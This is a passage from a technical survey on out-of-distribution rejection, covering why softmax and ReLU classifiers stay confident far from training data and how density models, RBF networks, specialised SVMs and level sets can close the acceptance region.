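Every term $s_m - s_k$ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to 0 as $\beta$ grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest slope. A tie between classes $m$ and $k$ requires $(v_m - v_k) \cdot x = 0$. If $v_m$ and $v_k$ differ, this holds only on a plane through the origin, and finitely many planes take up no volume. The theorem therefore covers almost every ray, provided that no two classes have the same vector in any polytope. In the two-class example, the tie occurs on the vertical axis, where the confidence stays at 0.5. Along the ray through (0.1, 5), the confidence rises from 0.60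 at that point to 0.9997 at (2, 100).

A ReLU network can violate the theorem's condition. With $\sigma$ for the ReLU, the function $\sigma(x+1) - 2\sigma(x) + \sigma(x-1)$ rises from 0 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 0$, falls back to 0 at $x = 1$ and stays there. A network whose scores consist only of such functions has constant scores far from the data. But the slopes have to cancel exactly, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would do this unless its output were constant anyway. They conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem. The theorem does allow for special weights in the same architecture that would avoid it, but the paper gives no method for training a network towards them.

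For a network that meets the condition, almost every ray enters the acceptance region at some point and never leaves it, whatever the threshold.

### Temperature, entropy and ensembles

Temperature scaling divides every class score by a constant $T$ before the softmax, which lowers the confidence when $T$ is above 1. It also divides every slope by $T$, but a positive difference between slopes stays positive, so the confidence still approaches 1, but $T$ times farther out. In the two-class example with $T = 10$, a threshold of 0.95 rejects the strip between −7.4 and 7.4, which contains almost all known inputs, and still accepts everything beyond it.

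Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the ray argument to other measures of uncertainty. They increase one feature at a time and show that, under mild conditions, the entropy of the confidences, their variance across several networks, and the mutual information between the label and the network's weights all approach fixed values. The result also covers ensembles, which average the confidences of separately trained networks. Far from the training data, each member gives almost all its confidence to one class. If three of five members converge on "right" and two on "left", the average confidence is about 0.6 and the system rejects the input. If all five converge on the same class, it accepts. An ensemble therefore rejects distant inputs only in directions where its members disagree.

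### Maximum logit and energy

The softmax discards any amount that all the class scores have in common, so a natural remedy is to use the scores directly. One option is the maximum logit, the largest class score. Another is the energy, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses to detect unknown inputs:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)/T}.$$

The system rejects inputs with a low maximum logit or a high energy. The two scores behave alike far from the data, because $-E(x)$ is at least the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $T \log K$. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the highest confidence equals the maximum logit plus the energy. *On-site Noise Exposure technique for noise-robust machine fault classification* (2023) accordingly describes the softmax score as an energy score biased by the maximum logit.

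On the last piece of a ray, the maximum logit changes like $\beta \max_k s_k$. Beyond some point, the system therefore accepts every input if the largest slope is positive and rejects every input if all the slopes are negative. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between slopes, but whether the maximum logit rises or falls depends on their signs, so the ray theorem does not settle whether the boundary is open. A linear classifier has an open boundary unless all its scores are constant, because reversing the direction of a ray reverses the sign of every slope, so any nonzero slope is positive in one of the two directions.

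Ordinary training does not fix the signs either. In the two-class example, the class scores $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$ give the right confidences. Adding $-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ to both leaves every confidence and the cross-entropy unchanged, but it changes the maximum logit completely:

| Point | Highest confidence | Maximum logit, original scores | Maximum logit, common term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 4 | 2 |
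| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 50) | 0.9997 | 4 | −1,248 |
| (10, 0) | 1.0000 | 20 | −30 |

With the original scores, the maximum logit is $2|x_1|$, and a threshold on it rejects a vertical strip, just as a threshold on confidence does. With the common term added, rejecting points whose maximum logit is below −2.5 leaves exactly the points within distance 3 of a centre, so the boundary is closed. A ReLU network cannot compute the squares, but it can compute the common term $-3(|x_1| + |x_2|)$, which also makes every slope negative.

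Developers can push a network towards negative slopes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* proposes further training that lowers the energy of known inputs and raises the energy of images from an additional, unlabelled collection. This shapes the common term wherever the extra images lie. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, allows only negative weights in the last layer and puts a ReLU just before it, so the numbers that layer receives are never negative. If any of these numbers grows along a ray, all the class scores fall without limit and the system rejects the input. If none grows, the scores level off and the system may keep accepting inputs.

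### Bounded inputs and newer architectures

Images have bounded pixel values, so no ray runs to infinity inside the set of valid images, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly there. To see what happens in practice, they scaled up images of random noise until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images fell outside the permitted pixel range, so the researchers clipped them back to it. The networks still gave more than 98% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%. The theorem does not predict this result, but the scaling procedure it suggests also finds confident mistakes among valid images.

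Other inputs have no such bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) studies predictions that take time as an input, and finds on synthetic and real data that these predictions reach their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the patient's recorded time points.

Many current networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the GELU, which is close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to the identity for very positive ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU flattens on one side, but these networks combined units with positive and negative input weights. When class scores grow this way at different rates, softmax confidence approaches 1, as with the ReLU.

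Normalisation has a larger effect. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single such step anywhere keeps the expected output bounded on all inputs, however far from the data. Small real networks behaved the same way. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since the paper also shows that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still produce unbounded outputs.

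The accepted region can stay open even when the class scores are bounded. Two class scores that stay between −3 and 3 still allow a confidence of 0.9975. Normalising a layer's values gives the same result if they are all first multiplied by 10, so a ReLU network with this step generally approaches fixed class scores along each ray. If the confidence settles above the threshold, the system accepts every input far enough along that ray. The boundary closes only if the confidence settles below the threshold in every direction, and cross-entropy on the training data does not require this.

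The most encouraging evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, as reported by Rocha and colleagues. Across eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers, outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction gives each class a confidence of 0.1, which any higher threshold rejects. For a medical classifier whose training data are 97% healthy, it gives "healthy" a confidence of 0.97, which a threshold of 0.95 accepts. Because the drift is only a tendency, individual unfamiliar inputs can still get a confident label.

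### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower the confidence through training. Their simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), adds noise images to the training data and penalises the highest confidence on them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) first searches near each noise image $u$ for the version with the highest confidence, and penalises that:

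$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{\|u' - u\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u')\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, with $y_i$ the correct class of example $i$. The search may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average highest confidence was:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
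|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 other classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

ACET did not harm the labelling of known inputs. Its test error was 8.44%, against 8.87% for ordinary training. It removed the confidence on noise and most of the confidence on house numbers, but did not reduce it on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look most like the training images. The boundary also stayed open, because scaling up noise images still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For handwritten digits the factor rose from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$, while for a network trained on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

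### Attaching a density model

The theorem applies to the classifier's own scores, so an additional component can override them far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine an ordinary classifier with two density models, $p_{\text{in}}$ for known inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ for everything else. With $M$ classes and a weight $\lambda$, the combined confidence is

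$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the classifier's confidence $p_k(x)$ and the uninformative value $1/M$. Each density model is a mixture of Gaussians that are round under a distance adapted to the data. If every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ is wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$, then $p_{\text{in}}$ falls faster with distance, and the confidence in every class tends to $1/M$ in all directions, even if the classifier is a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from distances to the training examples.

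Suppose the two-class example uses the true densities for $p_{\text{in}}$, a single Gaussian at the origin with standard deviation 10 for $p_{\text{out}}$, and $\lambda = 1$. The confidence is 0.99 at (2, 0), drops below 0.95 about 1.9 above that point, and equals 0.5 to more than 500 decimal places at (2, 50). The closed boundary also rejects some known inputs, since about 6% of the right-hand class lies more than 1.9 above or below its centre.

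Meinke and Hein also derived an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball around any point. They used it to find balls around noise images where their model's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 1.1 times $1/M$, then searched the same balls for images that other detection methods would accept. Every other method failed this test on at least one dataset. They chose Gaussian mixtures over more powerful image models because they could control a mixture's density far from the training data but had no direct way to do so with those models.

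## Which classifiers can enclose a region at all

Meinke and Hein close the boundary by adding density models to a classifier whose own boundary is open. Some classifiers can enclose a class without added density models, even when trained only on known classes. Whether a classifier can do this depends largely on its mathematical form.

The decision regions of an ordinary classifier fill the whole space, so at least one is unbounded, but an individual class may still have a bounded region. Developers use this in one-vs-all classification, where they train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, with the other classes as counterexamples, and reject an input if every classifier outputs "no". If every "yes" region is bounded, the boundary is closed.

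### Counting half-spaces

A region with flat sides is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each side. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ or fewer half-spaces cannot enclose a point. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) gives a short proof. Let $A$ be a matrix with $d$ columns and at most $d$ rows, so that each row of $Ax < b$ defines one half-space, and let $x$ be a point in all of them.

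If $A$ is square and invertible, the planes meet in a single point $w$, where $Aw = b$. Moving from $x$ directly away from $w$ keeps every inequality true, because every entry of $Ax - b$ is negative:

$$A\big(x + \lambda(x - w)\big) = Ax + \lambda(Ax - b) < b \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

In all other cases, some nonzero direction $v$ has $Av = 0$, so moving along $v$ leaves the left-hand side unchanged. Either way, the region contains a ray from $x$ to infinity.

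Three half-planes are enough to enclose a region in the plane. The conditions $x_2 > -1$, $x_1 + x_2 < 4$ and $x_2 < x_1$ enclose the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (5, −1) and (2, 2), which contains the centre of the right-hand class. Dropping any one condition leaves a wedge that runs to infinity. Three half-planes can fail to enclose a region, for example if their edges are parallel.

The lemma applies to the last layer of most neural networks, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the network assigns an input to a class if that class's score exceeds the other 999, and each comparison defines a half-space in feature space. Since 999 is less than 2,048, every class has an unbounded region there. There are at least 1,049 independent directions along which the differences between scores, and therefore the confidences, stay constant.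 Thresholds on the maximum logit or the energy cannot bound the region either, because both depend only on the 1,000 class scores, which stay constant along at least 1,048 directions.

These statements concern all lists of 2,048 numbers, but a network may be able to produce only some of them. Suppose a network turns a point in the plane into the three features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The points in feature space whose third feature is below 9 form a single, unbounded half-space. But the features the network can produce lie on a bowl-shaped surface, and the half-space contains only the bottom of the bowl. In the input space, the accepted region is a disc of radius 3. The shape of a region in input space therefore depends on the layers before the last one.

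### One hidden layer

The bowl has three features for two inputs, and having more features than inputs matters. In *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, Gori and Scarselli (1998) proved that a network of sigmoid units always draws open boundaries if it has no more hidden units than inputs. Each sigmoid unit computes a weighted sum $t$ and outputs $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which lies between 0 and 1.

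A network with a single hidden layer needs more hidden units than inputs to enclose a region. If it has fewer, moving in some direction through input space changes none of the weighted sums, so the output is constant along that direction. If the numbers are equal and the weights are invertible, the hidden layer maps the input space one-to-one onto the inside of a cube whose faces correspond to infinity. The output layer divides this cube with a plane, which must reach the faces, so the boundary runs to infinity.

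A third unit makes a closed boundary possible. Each of the three steep sigmoid units can be close to 1 on the inner side of one edge of the triangle above and close to 0 on the other side. If the classifier accepts an input when the three outputs add up to more than 2.5, the accepted region is roughly the triangle. Far out in any direction, at least one unit is close to 0, so the sum cannot stay above 2.5. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 opens the boundary because, for example, two units stay close to 1 at any distance straight below the triangle.

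The hidden layer is the same in both versions, so counting units cannot tell them apart. A full check must cover every combination of on and off units that occurs in some distant direction. There are six such combinations for three units and two inputs, but up to 524,288 for 20 units and 10 inputs. Gori and Scarselli prove that deciding whether a network's boundaries are closed is NP-hard, so every known method becomes impractically slow on some large networks. They conclude that these networks are unsuitable for tasks that need reliable rejection, especially verification, where a system checks a claimed identity.

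NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and small cases are feasible. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) gives an algorithm that computes the exact shape of a ReLU network's decision boundary, including the parts that extend to infinity. One demonstration uses a network with 3 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 8 units. The running time grows polynomially with the number of hidden units but exponentially with the number of inputs, so the check is practical for a handful of sensor readings but not for photographs.

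### Deep, narrow networks

Adding layers does not remove the restriction. Beise and colleagues proved that if no layer of a network, including the output layer, has more units than the number of inputs $d$, then every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. The theorem holds for networks of any depth, provided that the activation is a ReLU or a continuous, strictly monotonic function such as the sigmoid.

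In the proof for strictly monotonic activations, Beise and colleagues first pad narrow layers with zeros and change the weights slightly, so that every weight matrix before the last layer is square and invertible. They choose the change so that the component under study can only shrink. The layers before the last one then form a continuous function $\varphi$ that maps different inputs to different points. Suppose that some component $C$ is bounded.

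1. The last layer assigns the class on a set $\Omega$, which is an intersection of at most $d-1$ half-spaces. By the counting lemma, $\Omega$ is unbounded.
2. The image $\varphi(C)$ is bounded because $\varphi$ is continuous. It also contains none of its own edge points, by a theorem of Brouwer about continuous one-to-one functions between spaces of equal dimension.
3. A bounded set of this kind cannot fill $\Omega$, so some edge point $y$ of $\varphi(C)$ lies in $\Omega$. This point is the image of an edge point $x$ of $C$.
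4. Since $y$ is in $\Omega$, the network gives the class to $x$ and to all points close to it. But then $x$ belongs to $C$, which contradicts step 3, because $C$ contains none of its edge points.

A ReLU can map different inputs to the same output, so ReLU networks need an extra argument. When a unit is off, lowering its weighted sum further doesn't affect later layers, so the region continues in that direction.

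Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, reached the same limit by studying the boundary. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements*, credit Hanin and Sellke with a third independent proof for ReLU networks. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows further that in a fully connected ReLU network with no hidden layer wider than the input, the region where the output is positive has either zero or infinite volume, so even an unbounded region cannot taper off enough to have a finite volume.

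### Why the width theorem does not settle image networks

A layer's width is the number of values it outputs. A 32-by-32-pixel color photograph has 3,072 input values, but a convolutional layer that applies 64 filters at every pixel outputs 65,536. The theorem does not apply to a network that has even one layer this wide, no matter how narrow the later layers are.

The activation can also violate the condition. The GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, so it is not monotonic. A single GELU unit with one input outputs less than −0.1 only when its input lies between about −1.5 and −0.25, so a network of width one can enclose a bounded region.

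Many image networks also have residual layers, which add their result to their input instead of replacing it. Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, explain the effect through critical points, where a function's slope is zero in every direction. A smooth score that is positive only inside a bounded region has a peak there, which is a critical point. Ordinary narrow networks with smooth monotonic activations have no critical points. When Kuehn and colleagues trained such a network, with two units per layer, to separate a disc from the ring around it, the region it assigned to the disc extended through the ring in a "tunnel". A residual network of the same width typically had no tunnel when trained from standard starting weights, but had one when the starting weights were scaled towards zero. They prove that critical points also disappear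 when the added part of each layer is too small or too large relative to the part passed on unchanged.

A network just over the width limit may still be too narrow. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that, apart from exceptional thresholds, each decision region of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $d+1$ units has at most one bounded component. So in the two-class example, a single such network with three hidden units cannot accept a separate disc around each centre and reject everything else.

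*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tests whether loops inside a region can be filled in without leaving it. It treats the width results as limits that apply to some architectures but do not determine the shape of regions in the classifiers it studies. For wide ReLU networks, the ray theorem described earlier is more informative because it holds at any width, with confidence approaching 1 along almost every ray.

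### Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel

The classifiers so far have units that stay on over a whole half-space. A different kind of classifier gives each training example an influence that fades with distance. The most common is the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which answers "yes" when

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2} + b > 0.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for examples of the class and −1 for counterexamples, the weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ come from training, $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence fades, and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

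Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that the "yes" region is bounded if and only if the bias is negative. Far from all training examples, every exponential is close to 0, so $f(x)$ is close to $b$. If $b$ is negative, $f$ is always negative beyond some distance, so the "yes" region is bounded. If $b$ is positive, $f$ is always positive beyond some distance, so the region is unbounded. If $b$ is zero, the sign far away depends on the layout of the examples. The "only if" half needs an exception in this case, because a positive example with counterexamples on all sides can have a bounded region.

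In the two-class example, put one training example of weight 1 at each centre, set $\gamma = 0.5$, and ask for the right-hand class:

| Bias | Where the classifier answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | A patch around (2, 0) that extends at most 2.15 from it |
| 0 | The whole half-plane to the right of the vertical axis |
| 0.1 | Everywhere except a patch around (−2, 0) |

Of these biases, only −0.1 makes the classifier reject (2, 50). With that bias, it also rejects (0, 0), where the contributions of the two examples cancel, and at least 10% of the right-hand class.

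Ordinary training often produces a negative bias. Across 22 datasets, Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that an average of 98.5% of one-vs-all classifiers had a negative bias. They suggest this is because the counterexamples come from several classes and tend to surround the class in question. When they instead trained each classifier on a pair of classes, the figure was 50.3%. About half is expected, because swapping the two labels in a pair reverses the sign of the bias.

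Having a negative bias in 98.5% of classifiers is not enough to close the boundary reliably. If each of ten classifiers in a system independently had a 1.5% chance of a non-negative bias, about one system in seven would have an open boundary. Processing the scores afterward may not close it. Mendes Júnior and colleagues note that the probability-of-inclusion method of Jain, Scheirer and Boult can leave the region unbounded when the bias falls within the range of scores used to fit its probability model.

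Their own method, the specialised support vector machine, adds the bias to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + \lambda b.$$

The first term favours a wide gap between the classes, $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ violates the gap, and $C$ sets how heavily violations are penalised. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the bias. In the solution, the total weight of the class's own examples exceeds that of the counterexamples by $\lambda$, whereas in an ordinary support vector machine the two totals are equal. In the two-example case, $\lambda = 0.2$ changes the weights from 1 and 1 to about 1.1 and 0.9, and the bias from 0 to −0.1.

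Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that a suitable $\lambda$ exists whenever $C$ is at least 1. They choose it by trying several values and ruling out any that give a non-negative bias on the validation data. They have no proof that the chosen value also works on the full training set, but it did for every classifier in their experiments. The largest permitted $\lambda$ gives every example of the class the same weight and every counterexample a weight of zero, so the other classes have no effect on the classifier.

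### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function network computes its class scores in a similar way, as $f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$, and then applies the softmax. Hein and colleagues bound its confidence far from the training examples $x_l$. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let $\alpha$ be the largest of these sums. At a distance $r$ from the nearest example, no two class scores can differ by more than $\alpha e^{-\gamma r^2}$. With $K$ classes, every confidence therefore lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ as soon as

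$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

For 10 classes with $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $\log(10/0.693) = 2.67$, so the confidence is at most 0.2 beyond a distance of about 1.63. Any confidence threshold above 0.2 then gives a closed boundary. Raising $\alpha$ to 1,000 increases the distance only to 2.70, but lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01 increases it to 16.3. The boundary is closed in all three cases, and $\gamma$ mainly determines how tight it is.

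The result depends on the formula having no constant terms. Adding a constant of 6 to the score of one class out of ten would make the confidence in that class approach 0.98 far from the data, and a threshold of 0.95 would accept every input there. A positive bias in a support vector machine has the same effect.

Developers can also use radial basis functions as the output layer of an ordinary network. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) compares this layer with a softmax layer on the same kind of small network. The softmax version has low confidence only where classes are ambiguous, while the radial version also has low confidence where there are few training examples.

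### From possible to actual enclosure

These results describe what a classifier's formula allows. Beise and colleagues tested what training produces. They trained ReLU networks to separate points on a small sphere from points on a larger one around it, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, and repeated the training 100 times for each of 24 set-ups. Networks no wider than the input never classified all the test points correctly, as the theorem predicts. Networks one unit wider sometimes did, but some of the set-ups in 8 and 20 dimensions failed in all 100 runs, although a solution exists.

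In that experiment the outer sphere surrounds the inner one with counterexamples, so a classifier can label every point correctly only by enclosing the inner sphere. Real datasets may not require this. Beise and colleagues also trained narrow networks on handwritten digits, handwritten letters and pictures of clothing, and reached 100% accuracy on the training data at widths far below the number of pixels. Unbounded regions did not lower these networks' training accuracy, so training to separate the known classes gave no pressure to close them.

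A classifier built entirely from functions that fade with distance from their centres can still have an open boundary. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a network with several layers of radial basis functions on four crescent-shaped classes. Training placed centres near only three of the classes. Examples of the fourth were far from every centre, so each layer turned them into a vector of zeros, which a centre at zero near the end of the network labelled correctly. Every input far from all the data also became a vector of zeros, so the network gave it the fourth label with high confidence.

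Khanna and colleagues then added a factor that suppresses an input's signal in all later layers once the input is far from every centre in one layer. This had little effect at first because, during training, at least one centre in each layer became so wide that almost no input was far from it. The confident areas stayed close to the training data only when the researchers also weakened the output of wide centres. The earlier network had also labelled the four crescents accurately, so its open boundary could not be detected from its accuracy on known classes.

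## Density estimation: accepting only where the data are probable

Density estimation aims to close the boundary more directly than Khanna and colleagues' changes inside their network. The developer leaves the classifier unchanged, estimates how densely the known inputs fill each part of the input space, and rejects any input where the estimate is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this safeguard for neural networks in 1994.

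### Density level sets

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of known inputs and $t$ a positive number. The density level set is the set of all points where the density is at least $t$:

$$L_t = \{x : p(x) \ge t\}.$$

The classifier labels only inputs in $L_t$. Its score for an input is $-\log p(x)$, and it rejects scores above $-\log t$.

The volume of a level set can never exceed $1/t$. The density adds up to 1 over the whole space, so it adds up to at most 1 over $L_t$, where it is never below $t$:

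$$1 \;\ge\; \int_{L_t} p(x)\,dx \;\ge\; t \cdot \text{volume}(L_t).$$

A half-plane has infinite volume, so no level set can contain one. The limit holds for every density in any number of dimensions.

The region can have finite volume and still be unbounded. For example, a density on the number line can equal 1 between $n$ and $n + 2^{-n}$ for every whole number $n \ge 1$, and 0 elsewhere. This is a valid density because the intervals have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Its level set at $t = 0.5$ has a total length of 1, within the limit of 2, but contains points arbitrarily far from zero.

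Spikes of this kind cannot occur if the density tends to zero as distance from the origin grows, because it then falls below $t$ everywhere outside some ball. A Gaussian meets this condition if its covariance matrix is non-singular, meaning that the distribution has some spread in every direction. A mixture (weighted sum) of finitely many such Gaussians also meets it. A class with fewer training examples than dimensions always gives a singular covariance matrix. Some programs then use a "pseudo-inverse", which ignores the directions without spread, and the accepted region becomes a slab that extends to infinity along them.

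### The four points again

In the two-class example, the density of known inputs is the average of the two class densities. A threshold of $t = 0.004$ rejects about 4% of known inputs. The accepted region has an area of about 36, far below the limit of 250.

| Point | Density | Density above 0.004? | Confidence above 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.080 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 0.022 | Yes | No |
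| (2, 50) | $1.1 \times 10^{-544}$ | No | Yes |
| (10, 0) | $1.0 \times 10^{-15}$ | No | Yes |

The density rule and the confidence rule disagree on every point except the centre of the class. The density adds the two classes together, so it is fairly high at (0, 0), where both contribute, but the confidence depends only on their ratio.

Raising the density threshold is a poor way to reject (0, 0), because the threshold would have to exceed 0.0215 and the system would then reject about a quarter of all known inputs. A developer who wants both kinds of rejection can require an input to pass both tests. This gives a closed boundary that also excludes the ambiguous strip between the classes.

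### The shapes that different estimators draw

These figures use the true density, which a developer has to estimate from examples. The estimator determines which shapes the accepted region can take.

Thresholding the density of a single Gaussian accepts an ellipsoidal region, because the log-density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. A Gaussian fitted to both classes at once is centred at (0, 0), with variance 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. Its density is 0.071 at (0, 0) and 0.048 at (2, 0), so the ambiguous point (0, 0) is scored as the most familiar. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example of the same failure, in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at a point highly atypical of the data.

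A mixture of Gaussians accepts a region made up of rounded pieces. With one component per class and a threshold of 0.004, the region is two discs joined by a neck about 3.7 wide. When the threshold is above 0.0215, the discs separate. The developer has to choose the number of components, and a mixture with too few fails in the same way as a single Gaussian.

A kernel density estimate puts a small Gaussian bump on each of the $n$ training examples and averages them:

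$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\, e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2h^2}.$$

The width $h$ of the bumps is the bandwidth. With enough examples, the estimate can follow a region of any shape, and one type of one-class classifier turns into a kernel estimate at an extreme setting. The region is always bounded, because the average of the bumps at $x$ cannot exceed the height of the nearest one. If $\delta$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, acceptance requires

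$$\delta \le h\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{t\,(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}}.$$

With $h = 0.5$ and $t = 0.004$ in the plane, every accepted input lies within 1.59 of a training example.

The bandwidth $h$ determines whether the accepted region is many small islands or one large area. With 1,000 training examples and $h = 0.01$, the region in the two-class example consists mostly of islands with a radius of 0.035, and the system rejects more than 80% of new inputs from the known classes. A large bandwidth blurs the classes together. Averaged over possible training sets, the estimate equals the true density with each class's variance raised from 1 to $1 + h^2$, so the two peaks merge into one at the origin once $h$ exceeds $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73). At $h = 2$, this average is higher midway between the classes (0.0213 at (0, 0)) than at a class center (0.0191 at (2, 0)).

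### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function $f$, trained so that the known inputs, once transformed, follow a standard Gaussian. The density at an input is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p_Z$ is the Gaussian density and the last term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. If the stretching is the same everywhere, the accepted region is a ball seen through the inverse of $f$. It can bend around the data and is always bounded.

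Most flows let the stretching vary, so the region can be unbounded. A common building block, the affine coupling layer, copies part of the input and uses it to shift and rescale the rest. Consider a flow in the plane that leaves $x_1$ alone and replaces $x_2$ by $x_2 e^{s(x_1)}$, with $s(x_1) = x_1^2/2$. Along the horizontal axis, the Gaussian term in the log-density falls by $x_1^2/2$ and the volume term rises by the same amount, so the density stays at $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.159. The level set at $t = 0.1$ is an infinitely long strip that narrows like $e^{-x_1^2/2}$. Its area is about 4.8, within the limit of $1/t = 10$. An upper limit on the stretching keeps the region bounded, because the Gaussian term then pulls the density to zero.

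Some developers drop the volume term and threshold the distance of $f(x)$ from the origin. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, train a flow on expert demonstrations and correct a robot's proposed movement only if its squared distance is unusually large compared with those of held-out expert movements. With the exact inverse, the accepted movements would form a bounded region. For speed, they estimate the distance in a single step, which does not guarantee that the region is bounded.

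### How many examples a density needs

To estimate the density near a point, a developer needs examples near it. A round Gaussian class with standard deviation 1 is densest at its centre, but the share of examples within distance 1 of the centre falls from 39% in two dimensions to about 1 in 5,800 in ten dimensions and about 1 in $6 \times 10^{79}$ in 100 dimensions. No real training set in 100 dimensions therefore contains an example near the most probable point.

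Kernel density estimates need many more examples as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. For smooth densities, the squared error of the best-tuned estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving this error takes 2.8 times as many examples in two dimensions and 67 million times as many in 100.

Gaussian mixtures and flows need fewer examples because their formulas assume a great deal about the density, and those assumptions determine the density where there are no data. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) points out that a flow would get the highest training score by putting all its density on the training examples. Real flows score well below that, and infinitely many densities reach any lower score. These densities can differ completely on unknown inputs, so the training score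 can't determine which of them is right.

### What a level set does better than any other region

A level set has the smallest volume of any region that holds the same share of the known inputs. To see why, let $A$ be any other region that holds at least as much probability as $L_t$. The part of $A$ outside $L_t$ must hold at least as much probability as the part of $L_t$ outside $A$. But the density is below $t$ in the first part and at least $t$ in the second, so the first part must have at least as much volume. Adding the shared part to both sides gives $\text{volume}(A) \ge \text{volume}(L_t)$. Level sets are therefore the minimum volume sets that Davenport and colleagues set out to learn.

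Accepting only where the density exceeds a threshold is also the best test against unknown inputs spread uniformly. If such inputs fill a large ball around the data, the false acceptance rate is the accepted volume divided by the ball's volume, and no region with the same false rejection rate has a smaller volume. In the two-class example, the false acceptance rate is about 0.12% when unknown inputs are spread uniformly over a disc of radius 100. When $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, the density ratio in the optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues likewise depends only on $p_{\text{in}}$.

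### Uniform in which coordinates?

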